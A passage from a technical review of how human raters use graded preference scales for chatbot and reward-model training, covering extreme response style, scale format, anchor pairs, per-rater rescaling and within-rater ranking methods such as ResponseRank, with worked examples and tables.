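Extreme response style can also make correlations too small. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* reports that it increases the spread of scores and lowers correlations. The pattern in the neuroticism scores explains how the style can either raise or lower a correlation. It can create a correlation when most people's answers to two questionnaires fall on the same side of the midpoint, because it moves both scores in the same direction. If their answers fall on both sides, it moves scores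 in different directions and makes a real relationship harder to see.

Schoenmakers and colleagues cite a case in which ignoring extreme response style weakened a relationship, reducing the variance that a model explained from 69.5% to 53.5%. They take the figures from Lau's 2007 doctoral dissertation at the University of Minnesota. The reduction is equivalent to a fall from 0.83 to 0.73 in the correlation between predicted and actual values. This loss is substantial, but a single result is a poor guide to the typical size of the effect. Researchers have also found that extreme responding had a negligible effect on the relationship between individualism and satisfaction with life.

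*Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* cites a study in which response styles accounted for up to 43% of the variance in people's answers. That variance isn't necessarily harmful. In *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*, researchers used questionnaires to predict students' grades and test scores. When they separated extreme responding from the rest of the answers, some of the predictive power of a measure of academic control moved to students' use of the low end of the scale. Removing that style entirely would have removed useful information about the students.

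Simulations help explain why the results differ so much. Plieninger's *Mountain or Molehill?* (2017) found that response styles generally caused very little bias in questionnaire results unless they were correlated with the attitude being measured, in which case the bias could be substantial. In Schoenmakers and colleagues' PISA data, the correlation between extreme style and attitude averaged about zero in one family of models. In another family, it was negative on average among the datasets that family fitted best. The bias could therefore be small in many questionnaires and large in some.

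The same condition matters for graded comparisons. Suppose half the raters prefer A and perceive a difference of 1, while the other half prefer B and perceive −1. If both halves contain the same mix of styles, the average score is correctly zero. But if everyone who prefers A uses the scale like the extreme rater and everyone who prefers B uses it like the tie-prone rater, the average is (0.89 − 0.53)/2, or 0.18. An analyst who applied the moderate rater's thresholds would report a gap of 0.23 in favour of A. For the average to be zero, about 63% of the raters would have to prefer B.

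## Designing the scale and anchoring the raters

These biases arise because raters place their thresholds differently, so developers can reduce them by designing a scale that raters are more likely to use alike. The number, wording and layout of the categories can affect where the thresholds fall. Developers can also use anchors, which are examples or items with an agreed position on the scale, to align raters or to measure how much they differ.

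### How many categories

Each added category captures more information about the perceived difference, but less than the one before. The table shows how much information one label from the moderate rater gives about d, as a percentage of the information in the perceived difference x. At 50%, an analyst would need twice as many labels as values of x to estimate d with the same precision. The seven-point format adds a third strength, which the rater uses when x is above 3.

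| Format | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 59% | 32% |
| A, tie or B | 72% | 42% |
| Five points | 92% | 75% |
| Seven points | 96% | 93% |

The third strength helps mainly with large gaps. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the rater's thresholds. In practice, each extra strength adds another threshold that the analyst must estimate and that raters can place differently. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (1985), a simulation of a clinical rating scale, similarly found that agreement between raters improved as the scale grew to seven points, but not substantially after that, even at 100 points.

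People answer differently when the number of categories changes. *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* (Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert, 2010) randomly assigned 1,207 Belgian men to one of eight agreement scales, which had four to seven points and labels on either every point or only the ends. Offering three levels of agreement instead of two reduced extreme responding, as did adding a midpoint. Part of the reduction is automatic, because each end category covers less of the scale when there are more categories. When only the ends had labels, the third level also led more people to contradict themselves, for example by agreeing both that a product was important to them and that it didn't interest them.

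Weijters and colleagues recommend five points for the general public and seven for students and others who are used to questionnaires. They also advise including a midpoint, which fits the finding from personality questionnaires that people tended less toward extreme answers with five options than with four.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, reports a benefit from finer scales in AI training. People rated the toxicity of individual chatbot answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained seven language models on these ratings. On average, toxicity scores fell by 0.242 with the original ratings, 0.225 with a three-point version and 0.198 with a two-point version. However, they made the shorter versions by recoding the five-point ratings, and they left the neutral ratings out of the two-point version.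 The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping detail that raters have already given, but it did not test how they would have answered on a shorter scale.

An extra category also adds little if raters seldom use it or use it inconsistently. MultiPref records two strengths, and raters chose "slight" more often than "clear". When Kaufmann and colleagues tried to pair comparisons of different strengths, this imbalance left 33.1% of comparisons without a partner. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found the "slightly better" labels too inconsistent and tested models only on the "much better" ones. This gives more weight to raters who choose "much better" more readily. A pilot study could reveal both problems before a developer pays for the full dataset.

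### What the labels mean

Developers can define the strength of a preference by the size of the difference between two responses ("much better"), by the rater's confidence ("almost certainly better"), or by the consequences of the difference ("B would mislead the user and A would not"). Raters could follow any of these definitions correctly and still use the labels at different rates.

Suppose the instructions reserve the strongest label for cases where the rater is at least 90% sure that A is better. If the rater has no prior expectation about the pair, the chance that A is better given a perceived difference x is σ(x/s). The threshold for the strongest label is therefore m = s·ln 9, or about 2.2 times the rater's noise scale. A consistent rater with s = 0.5 needs a perceived difference of 1.1, while a noisy rater with s = 2 needs 4.4. On a pair with d = 2, the consistent rater gives A the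 strongest label 86% of the time and the noisy rater 23%.

If the instructions instead define the label by size, and both raters use m = 1.5, the figures are 73% and 56%. But when two answers are equally good, the noisy rater would then give one of them the strongest label 64% of the time, and the consistent rater would do so 9% of the time. Under the confidence wording, the rate would be 20% for both. Confidence labels therefore suit a developer who plans to treat them as probabilities, while size labels are better for estimating the gap between answers.

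Defining preference strength by consequences gives raters something more concrete to check, such as whether the user would have to ask again. This works only if raters agree about what would happen, and it may lead them to overlook style differences that have no obvious consequence. Having raters judge the same pairs under all three definitions would show which one brings their thresholds closest together.

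The wording of the labels also matters. *Choosing Response Categories for Summated Rating Scales* (1976) recommends measuring how far apart people place common labels and then choosing labels that are evenly spaced. The paper did this with college students for words expressing agreement, evaluation and frequency. Labels that are evenly spaced on average may still be unevenly spaced for an individual rater. Weijters, Geuens and Baumgartner (2013) compare two explanations of how wording affects answers. People may avoid a label because it sounds more extreme, or choose it because it is more familiar. On either explanation, changing or translating "much better" could move the threshold for choosing it, so a developer should test new wording before combining ratings collected with the old and new versions.

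It is less clear whether every point should have a label. In the Belgian experiment, full labelling reduced both extreme responding and contradictions. In a second experiment, the same researchers asked 226 British people how much they liked ten activities and how likely they were to do them in the next two weeks. For each of the nine activities they analysed, liking predicted intentions better when only the ends of the liking scale had labels. The researchers therefore recommend labelling only the ends in studies of how variables relate, and labelling every point when people will read the answers directly. Graded comparisons usually fall into the second group, because developers attach a margin or weight to each named strength.

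### Layout and medium

Raters can give more extreme answers when the same labels are closer together on the screen. Weijters, Millet and Cabooter (2021), in *Extremity in horizontal and vertical Likert scale format responses*, tested this in four experiments with fully labelled five-point agreement scales, using the same labels in each layout.

| Participants | More compact layout | Less compact layout |
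|---|---|---|
| 504 | Vertical list: 36.2% end answers | Horizontal row: 31.1% |
| 382 | Narrow row: 33.5% | Wide row: 25.1% |
| 814 | Narrow row: 17.6% | Wide row: 15.3% |
| 484 | Vertical list: 26.9% | Vertical list with more space: 24.7% |

The researchers suggest that people take visual distance as a cue to meaning, so an end category further from the middle seems more extreme. The effect is consistent but modest. If the moderate rater's "much better" labels on equal answers rose from 31.1% to 36.2%, m would fall from 1.69 to 1.51, a small change compared with the gap between the extreme rater (0.6) and the tie-prone one (2.5).

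The effect of layout on correlations is less certain. In the third experiment, 7 of the 91 correlations between attitudes differed significantly between layouts, but chance alone would produce about five. Device differences are a stronger reason for concern, because survey software often changes a horizontal row to a vertical list on phones. If younger raters use phones and older raters use laptops, a difference in layout could look like a difference in preference. The researchers recommend using one layout, ideally on similar devices, and recording which device each person used.

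Raters may also use a scale differently when they hear the options instead of reading them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read pairs of chatbot answers or hear them as synthetic speech. Participants scored each answer from 1 to 100 and then chose a winner or a tie. When they chose a winner, their two scores differed by an average of 41.7 points for text and 27.9 for audio. The researchers conclude that people have narrower decision thresholds for audio.

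However, the average difference among pairs with a winner would also be smaller if listeners gave the two answers more similar scores, so it does not measure the threshold directly. A narrower tie band should also shrink the differences on tied pairs, but these were slightly larger for audio (3.9 points) than for text (3.3). The smaller average may therefore reflect smaller perceived differences, or narrower use of the 100-point scale, more than a change in the tie band. In either case, thresholds estimated from text may not suit audio. The latent differences may not carry over either, because the two groups' average scores favoured the same answer on only 53 of 100 prompts.

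### Why thresholds drift

A rater's thresholds can also move as the material changes. Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he set out in *Category Judgment* (1965), proposes that people judge an item partly by its position within the range they have seen and partly by its rank. They spread the categories over that range, and they also tend to use each category equally often. Parducci developed the theory for single items, but it extends naturally to the size of a difference:

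- J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

Here R is the position within the range, from 0 for the smallest difference to 1 for the largest, and F is the rank on the same 0-to-1 scale. The weight w is often close to a half. Suppose a rater prefers A in every pair and says "much better" when J is above 0.5. The same pair, with a perceived difference of 1.0, appears in two sets:

- **Close pairs (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.2):** R = 0.8 and F = 0.75, so J = 0.775 and the rater says "much better".
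- **Wide pairs (0.2, 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.2):** R = 0.2 and F = 0.25, so J = 0.225 and the rater says "slightly better".

This could hide real changes. If successive versions of a chatbot become more alike, raters may gradually lower their thresholds, and the share of "much better" labels could stay the same while the differences shrink. The rising standard behind "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena may have a similar cause, since visitors had seen better answers by 2024.

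Showing raters the largest and smallest differences at the start addresses only the range. A difference of 2.0 has the same R in a set of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 2.0 and 4.2 as in a set of 0.2, 2.0, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2. But J is 0.60 in the first set and 0.35 in the second, because the pair ranks higher among mostly close pairs. Developers therefore also need to give raters a similar mix of pairs, in random order, throughout the project. Adding a few wide pairs can help when most pairs are close. With pairs of 3.0 and 4.2 added to the close set above, J for the 1.0 pair falls to 0.35 and the rater says "slightly better".

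Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in average scores over 20 pairs. Their participants saw the pairs in a balanced random order, so the theory would not predict much drift. A better test would be to change the mix of pairs halfway through and measure how raters label a fixed set of pairs before and after the change.

### Reference examples and training

Developers often show raters worked examples, such as a pair labeled "much better" with an explanation of why. Examples close to a threshold should be the most useful, because an obvious case of "much better" doesn't show where the category begins. This method assumes that raters see the examples as the developer does. A developer can test this by asking raters to label the examples before revealing the agreed answers. New pairs can then be used to check that raters have learned the boundary and not just the examples.

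In PPAINT, Zhao and colleagues showed the experts reference paintings for the score levels on each criterion before they began rating. The paintings came from outside the dataset, and experts could return to them at any time in a side panel. Even so, the experts varied widely in their use of the top and bottom scores. The study had no comparison group without reference paintings, so it can't show whether the paintings reduced these differences.

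In frame-of-reference training, which psychologists developed for workplace appraisals, raters judge practice cases, compare their ratings with those of experts, and discuss the reasons for any differences. In the meta-analysis *Rater Training Revisited* (2012), Roch, Woehr and colleagues found that this training improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation. The method assumes that the experts' ratings are right, which is easier to defend when raters are judging factual accuracy than when they are judging matters of taste.

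Telling raters to avoid a particular pattern is riskier. Bernardin and Pence (1980), in *Effects of Rater Training*, found that training people to avoid common rating errors reduced those errors but also made ratings less accurate. A rater told that they use "much better" too often may similarly avoid it even for pairs that deserve it. Feedback on specific pairs is safer because it shows the rater which uses of the label were wrong.

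### Repeated anchor pairs

A developer can monitor raters' thresholds by including the same anchor pairs in every batch. If a rater uses "much better" more often on these pairs in a later batch, the rater's threshold has probably moved. Detecting a rise in its use from 40% to 60% with 80% probability takes roughly 100 anchor judgments in each period. That is a lot for one rater, but ten raters who each judge ten anchors could reveal a shift in the group.

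Using the anchors to compare raters also requires assuming that everyone perceives them alike. Suppose an anchor has d = 1 for most people, but one rater cares more about the quality it illustrates and perceives it as d = 2. With m = 1.5 and a noise scale of 1, this rater says "A much better" 62% of the time. An analyst who assumes d = 1 would infer that m = 0.5 and wrongly discount the rater's strong labels on other material.

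The frequency of labels that favour the worse answer can reveal the error. If m were 0.5, the rater would call B "much better" 18% of the time, but the true figure is 3%. A few dozen judgments of anchors with this gap should usually reveal the difference. Repeatedly putting two anchors in the opposite order from everyone else is another warning sign, since thresholds alone can't cause that.

### Vignettes and calibration questions

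Survey researchers use anchoring vignettes to compare ratings from people who each judge something different, such as their own lives. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people in China and Mexico to rate how much say they had in government. They also asked them to use the same scale to rate short descriptions of imaginary people with more or less influence. The Chinese respondents rated themselves higher than the Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers compared each person's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes.

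The simplest version of the method records only whether a rating falls below, level with or above each vignette. For graded comparisons, fixed pairs can replace the vignettes. Suppose one rater calls a modest anchor "slightly better" and a large anchor "much better", while another calls both "much better". If each then calls a new pair "much better", the first rater has placed it level with the large anchor, but the second has placed it level with both, so it could be as small as the modest one. With only a few categories, many judgments will be this ambiguous. Ratings are also noisy. The moderate rater calls a pair with d = 1 "much better" only 38% of the time, so one label per anchor is not enough.

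The method rests on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the described situation in the same way, and response consistency means that people apply the same thresholds to the vignettes as to themselves. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both in *Slipping Anchor?*, using data on memory and mobility from older people in England. For equivalence, they checked whether different groups saw the same gap between two vignettes, and for consistency, they compared self-ratings with objective measures of health. The data contradicted both assumptions, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for mental functioning. Consistency may be easier to achieve in graded comparisons, because the rater does the same task with the anchors as with the other pairs.

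Calibration questions replace the descriptions with items that have the same objective answer for everyone. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave such questions to about 3,350 workers on Mechanical Turk. Some of the questions were visual, such as rating how dark a shape is. They used the answers to estimate each person's general use of the scale, then adjusted that person's well-being ratings to account for it. People used the scale in substantially different ways, and the adjustment changed the results of some analyses but not others.

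The procedure assumes that people perceive the calibration items the same way and that their rating habits carry over to the real questions. Ames found that response styles correlated only weakly between topics, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption when the calibration items are very different from the real questions. For chatbot answers, a closer calibration item would be a pair of answers that differ only in their number of factual errors. An analyst could then test whether a rater's thresholds on these pairs predict their labels on a separate set of ordinary overlap pairs.

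### Magnitude matching

Vignettes and calibration questions compare how people use labels, but taste researchers also want to know whether one person's sensation is stronger than another's. Labels alone can't show this, just as they can't show strength of feeling in the previous sections. Supertasters experience some tastes much more intensely than other people do, yet both groups may call their strongest tastes "very strong". *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (Bartoshuk et al., 2004) compares such labels to marks on an elastic ruler that stretches to fit each person's experience.

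In magnitude matching, people rate tastes and an unrelated sensation, usually the loudness of tones, on the same scale. Researchers then match each taste to the tone that the person finds equally intense. Supertasters match the same tastes to louder tones than other people do. This shows a difference in taste only if hearing doesn't differ between the groups in the same way.

Bartoshuk and colleagues compared this method with a scale whose top label was the strongest imaginable sensation of any kind. The two methods gave similar results for 100 people, which supports both, although each assumes that experiences other than taste are comparable between the groups. A developer could try the same approach by asking raters how long they would wait for a better answer, but impatient raters would then seem to care less about quality. Patience and concern for quality might well be related, unlike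 loudness and taste.

### Anchoring the combined scores

Anchors can also place scores from comparisons on a rating scale. Comparisons alone can rank paintings, but they don't show whether the best one deserves a 5 or a 3. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined the PPAINT experts' comparisons with some of the experts' ratings. For each category of painting and each criterion, they chose three to six anchor paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4, and preferred those on which the experts' scores varied least. They then calculated scores from the comparisons while pulling the anchors' scores towards their average ratings, and fitted an S-shaped curve to convert the results to the 1–5 scale.

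The scores came from two methods, an Elo system like the one that ranks chess players and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the 1–5 scale with anchors and 0.282 points without them. The rankings were almost identical in both cases, with correlations of 0.995 with anchors and 0.999 without, so the anchors affected the scale but not the order.

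The two methods agree more closely with anchors partly because both pull the same paintings towards the same values, so they would still agree if the anchor ratings were wrong. The researchers also tried several settings and adopted one that made the methods agree well. Under their baseline setting, the average difference between the methods was 0.241 with anchors, not far below the figure without them.

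The number of anchors also matters. When the researchers trained an AI model to score paintings using a similar method, its scores correlated with the experts' combined scores at 0.565 with five anchors and 0.695 with ten. Fifteen anchors gave no further improvement. The model's rankings were about equally accurate in all three cases, so checking only the rankings would not have revealed the problem with five.

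These anchors put the group's combined scores on a common scale, but they don't correct any individual expert's thresholds. If one expert reports a tie for a quarter of the pairs and another never reports one, the calculation uses both experts' answers unadjusted.

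## Adjusting labels without modelling the raters

An analyst can reduce the effect of raters' habits after the raters have finished. A full correction requires estimating each rater's thresholds. Simpler methods avoid this by discarding part of each label, or by comparing a label only with others from the same rater.

### Keeping only the direction

The method that makes the fewest assumptions about raters replaces each score with its sign: any preference for A becomes 1, any preference for B becomes −1, and a tie stays at 0. A rater's threshold for "much better" no longer matters. The method assumes only that raters treat the two positions alike. The standard Bradley–Terry loss works this way, and so does direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

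Discarding strength loses the most information when the differences are large. At d = 2, an analyst needs about 1.8 times as many judgments from the moderate rater with three labels as with five. The effect on training is less clear. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a method using strength labels beat ordinary DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3 prompts, with ties counted as half a win. But that method also adjusts for answer length and for how uncertain each prompt is, so strength labels may explain only part of the gain.

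The analyst still has to decide what to do with ties, and here the raters' habits affect the results again. The table shows how often the three raters from the first section appear to favour A at d = 1, where each of them actually perceives A as better 73% of the time.

| Rater | Ties | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, ties split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 16% | 77% | 72% |
| Extreme | 4% | 74% | 73% |
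| Tie-prone | 38% | 81% | 69% |

Dropping ties removes more than a third of the tie-prone rater's judgments and makes the rater look too certain. Splitting ties makes the same rater look too uncertain, and a Bradley–Terry model would then infer a gap of only 0.80. An analyst can run the analysis both ways to see whether the conclusions change. If they do, the direction of preference alone isn't enough, and the analyst needs a model that includes the tie band.

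### Rescaling each rater's scores

A more ambitious method keeps the strengths but puts each rater's scores on a common scale. WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, has done this with ratings from 0 to 100. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives the formula, which converts a raw score x into a z-score:

- z = (x − the rater's mean)/(the rater's standard deviation)

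Subtracting a rater's mean score is supposed to remove leniency, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, differences in how widely raters spread their scores. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, compared WMT raters who had scored the same translations and found that they used the scale very differently.

The formula assumes that raters see material of similar quality. If they don't, it removes real differences in quality along with the raters' habits, and a translation can score higher just because the others in its batch are worse. In an example from Knowles, a translation with a raw score of 50 gets a z-score of 0 if the other scores in the batch are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100.

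Knowles looked for this problem in WMT data from 2018 to 2020 by removing one translation system and recalculating the ranking of the rest. If z-scores corrected only for rating habits, the remaining systems should have stayed in the same order. When raters had scored sentences in the context of a document, removing the lowest-ranked system reordered the others in 18 of 25 rankings, and removing the highest-ranked one did so in 17. When raters had scored isolated sentences, removing the lowest-ranked system reordered the others in 4 of 21 rankings, and removing the highest-ranked one did so in none. Almost every batch of isolated sentences included every system, while many batches with document context did not. Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems trading places.

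Rescaling can still be worthwhile. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) used nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators to simulate repeated evaluations. They measured how often a second evaluation would preserve every significant difference found in the first. Z-scores made the rankings more stable, but the gain was often modest when each rater judged every system's translation of the same document and the work was evenly divided. The gain was larger when either condition was missing. They therefore strongly recommend assigning work this way and only weakly recommend z-scores. They also warn that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one.

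Rescaling needs enough scores from each rater. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, a program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah say that small samples are a common problem with such corrections. If a reviewer scores five papers, the standard error of their mean score is 45% of the standard deviation of their scores, so subtracting that mean can easily add more error than it removes.

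Subtracting each rater's mean makes less sense for graded comparisons than for ratings. A rating scale has no natural neutral point, so a high average may reflect leniency. In a comparison, zero already means that the rater saw no difference worth reporting, and a positive average may only mean that A was better in most of the rater's pairs. If a rater scores four pairs 2, 2, 1 and 2, the mean is 1.75, and subtracting it turns the 1, a mild preference for A, into −0.75, a preference for B. Favouring one position could also raise the average, but swapping the order of the answers deals with that.

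An analyst can leave zero where it is and adjust only the spread, by dividing each score by the rater's root mean square:

- adjusted score = y/r, where r = √(the mean of the rater's y²)

This adjustment works well if raters judge similar pairs. Suppose each of the three raters judges many pairs, with equal numbers at d = 0, 1 and 2. The table gives their expected scores before and after the adjustment.

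| Rater | r | d = 1, raw | d = 1, adjusted | d = 2, raw | d = 2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Extreme | 1.82 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 1.49 | 0.82 |
| Tie-prone | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.89 |

Most of the difference between the raters disappears, without any estimate of their thresholds. But two raters with identical thresholds can also give different scores if one receives clear pairs and the other receives close ones. The first might score them 2, 2, 1 and 2, and the second 1, 0, 0 and 1.

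- First rater: r = √(13/4) = 1.80, so "much better" becomes 2/1.80 = 1.11
- Second rater: r = √(2/4) = 0.71, so "slightly better" becomes 1/0.71 = 1.41

The second rater's "slightly better" now counts for more than the first rater's "much better", although the raw labels were right. Collecting more labels reduces only the part of this error that comes from chance. If one moderate rater judged only pairs with d = 4 and another judged only equal pairs, their values of r would settle at 1.94 and 1.38. The same label would then count 41% more from the rater who judged equal pairs.

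A single divisor also can't correct two thresholds. It keeps "much better" exactly twice as far from zero as "slightly better" for everyone, including a rater who almost never uses the stronger label. It fails if a rater's scores don't vary. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which collects ratings of emotion in videos, sets all of a rater's adjusted scores to zero in this case, while WMT removes the rater. In graded comparisons, r is zero for someone who reports only ties. Someone who always says "much better" gets adjusted scores of 1 and −1, which record only the direction of each preference.

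*ReasonEdit* (2026), a study of how to evaluate edited images, uses percentiles because scores from 1 to 5 are too coarse and uneven for z-scores. It starts from the share of a rater's scores that are at or below a given score, then smooths the result so that each category sits at the midpoint of the percentile range it covers. This lets the spacing between categories differ between raters, but it relies just as heavily on the raters having judged comparable material. In the example above, the first rater's "much better" covers the top three-quarters of their labels and has a midpoint of 0.625. The second rater's "slightly better" covers the top half and has a midpoint of 0.75, so it still wrongly ranks above the first rater's "much better".

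An analyst can avoid this error by calculating r from overlap pairs alone and applying it to everything else. Knowles suggests doing the same for z-scores, but cautions that raters may behave differently on the shared items if these are unlike the rest.

### Ranking comparisons within one rater

If "much better" means different things to different raters, an analyst can use it only to conclude that a rater saw a larger difference in one pair than in another pair that the same rater called "slightly better". ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed, trains a reward model on such conclusions. It can use any sign of preference strength, including labels and response times, and works as follows:

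1. The analyst divides the comparisons into strata, which are groups where the signal should mean the same thing throughout. With strength labels, each rater's comparisons can form a stratum.
2. Within each stratum, the analyst sorts comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Comparisons with the same label go into separate rankings, so with two strengths no ranking has more than two comparisons.
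3. The analyst adds a zero anchor to the bottom of every ranking. This is an artificial entry whose score is always 0.
4. The reward model scores the answers. Each comparison's score, s, is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.
5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices from the entries that remain. If a rater said "much better" about a comparison with score s₁ and "slightly better" about one with score s₂, the probability of the observed ranking is:

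- P = e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator is e⁰, from the zero anchor. The loss is −log P. If s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, P is 0.39 and the loss is 0.94. If the model swaps the two gaps, so that s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = 1.5, the loss rises to 1.67. If s₁ = 1.5 but s₂ = −0.5, the model scores the wrong answer higher in the second comparison, and the loss is 1.28. The ranking loss therefore trains the model on both direction and relative strength. The Bradley–Terry loss would be the same in the first two cases, because it treats each comparison separately.

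A comparison without a partner of a different strength is the only one in its ranking. P then becomes e^s/(e^s + 1), which equals σ(s), so the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The method assumes that a stronger label from a given rater usually means a larger difference, but it assumes nothing about where the thresholds are or how far apart they lie. It also avoids the mistake in the example with clear and close pairs. The first rater's labels produce one ranking with two comparisons, and the other two contribute only their direction. The second rater's two "slightly better" labels also contribute only their direction, and Kaufmann and colleagues discard ties.

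Avoiding that mistake discards a lot of information, and more from some raters than others. At d = 1, the extreme rater uses "much better" for 80% of the pairs on which they take a side. About 60% of those pairs would have no partner, compared with 8% for the moderate rater and 32% for the tie-prone one. The raters with the most unusual habits can therefore contribute little or no information about strength of preference.

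### How well ResponseRank works

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices, where they knew the true gaps. Each training set had 50 comparisons in five strata, and response time indicated the strength of each preference. They multiplied all the times in a stratum by a random factor to imitate fast and slow raters. They also tested a version that ranked all the comparisons together, and a regression that converted each response time directly into a gap using the formula that had generated the data, but without the random factors.

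The table shows the results when choices and times were otherwise free of noise. The first figure in each cell is the correlation between the true and learned gap sizes, and the second is the share of new choices the model predicted correctly.

| Method | Strata differ in speed | Strata have the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.53; 77.7% | 0.52; 77.2% |
| ResponseRank | 0.67; 82.1% | 0.66; 81.5% |
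| ResponseRank without strata | 0.42; 73.3% | 0.65; 81.2% |
| Regression on times | 0.23; 64.2% | 0.70; 83.2% |

When the strata differed, ranking everyone together worked less well than ignoring preference strength. (The paper's discussion describes this version as slightly better than Bradley–Terry, but its numerical results show it was worse.) Separating the strata barely hurt performance when they were the same. The regression did best when its assumption was exactly right and worst when it was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about giving every rater's "much better" the same numerical value.

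The simulations probably exaggerate what an analyst would gain from strength labels. Response times can put all of a rater's comparisons in order, while two strength levels can only order them in pairs. The simulated raters also differed so much in speed that one could easily take ten times as long as another. With a noisier model of how people make choices, ResponseRank's accuracy advantage over Bradley–Terry fell from 4.4 percentage points to 1.4.

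The researchers then trained reward models on MultiPref, using one randomly chosen judgment per pair and repeating each experiment with 30 different splits of the data. Ranking by stated strength within each rater gave a RewardBench 2 score of 53.2, compared with 52.6 for Bradley–Terry. The 0.6-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414), and the reported spread of results is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 2.

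On held-out MultiPref pairs, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.9%. However, Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. Even random strengths raised accuracy to 72.2%, so part of the improvement came from the ranking loss limiting overfitting. But random strengths lowered the RewardBench 2 score to 47.7, which suggests that the stated strengths contained useful information. Response times gave a similarly low score of 47.2. Analysts can check whether the order of the labels adds anything by shuffling the strengths, retraining, and seeing whether the results get worse.

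The best results came from a different measure of strength. For each pair, Kaufmann and colleagues calculated how much the four raters agreed. They counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, and subtracted preferences for the other answer. Ranking by agreement gave a RewardBench 2 score of 55.6, which was 3.0 points above Bradley–Terry. When they used the agreement scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss, the gain was only 0.5 points and not statistically significant.

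This is good evidence for learning from rankings, but weak evidence for correcting scale habits by separating raters. The agreement version had no strata and gave a "clear" or a "slight" the same weight whoever the rater was. It also used four judgments per pair, while the Bradley–Terry model used one. The researchers tried ranking stated strengths both across all raters and within each rater, but in their discussion they report no benefit from separating the raters.

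### When nothing is known about the scales

Ranking within raters can't show which of two items is better if a different rater scored each one. Wang and Shah prove that the scores still contain some information about which is better, even if the analyst assumes nothing about the raters' scales.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two items are randomly assigned to two raters, one each. Each rater scores their item on an unknown scale, on which a better item always gets a higher score. If one rater's scores always fall between 0 and 1 and the other's between 1 and 2, choosing the item with the higher score always selects the second rater's item, which is the better one half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule can beat a coin toss for every possible pair of scales.

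A rule that includes some chance can. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap between the scores. One option is w = gap/(1 + gap). Suppose the items are worth 0.8 and 0.3, and the second rater adds 1 to every score:

- If the first rater gets the better item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3. The higher score is misleading, but the gap is only 0.5, so the rule is still right 33% of the time.
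- If the second rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3. The gap is 1.5, and the rule is right 80% of the time.

The rule is right 57% of the time on average. It works because either rater would score the better item higher than the worse one. If one assignment of items to raters produces a misleading gap in scores, that gap must therefore be smaller than the correct gap under the other assignment, and the rule gives more weight to larger gaps. Wang and Shah extend the idea to ranking many items, and prove that a method using scores can beat any method that uses only each rater's order, if every true ranking is equally likely beforehand.

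This protection can reduce accuracy. In their simulation, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing when one rater was biased. When both raters were perfectly calibrated, it made about 25% fewer errors than guessing, but choosing the higher score would have made none.

Graded comparisons are less prone to the problem the rule addresses. If thresholds are symmetric, all raters share the same zero, and none of them can score every pair higher than another rater does. Suppose two pairs have gaps of d = 2 and d = 0, and the extreme and tie-prone raters are randomly assigned one pair each. With labels scored from −2 to 2, the rule identifies the larger gap 67% of the time, while choosing the higher score, with a coin toss to break ties, does so 75% of the time.

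## Estimating thresholds for each rater

The adjustments in the previous section either discard the strength of a preference or depend on raters having judged similar material. A per-rater threshold model avoids both problems by estimating each rater's thresholds together with the latent differences, but it needs more data and more assumptions.

In the opening example, the extreme rater says "A much better", the moderate rater says "A slightly better", and the tie-prone rater reports a tie. If the analyst knows each rater's thresholds, the gap that makes these labels most probable is 1.00. If the extreme and tie-prone raters had swapped labels, that gap would be 1.34. A model that gives every rater the moderate rater's thresholds estimates 1.14 in both cases, because it doesn't account for who gave which label.

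### Building the model

Estimation starts from the shared model in the first section, with symmetric thresholds at −m, −t, t and m. Symmetry is a reasonable default. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models with a separate threshold for each label, these scored lower than the symmetric version in ten of twelve comparisons.

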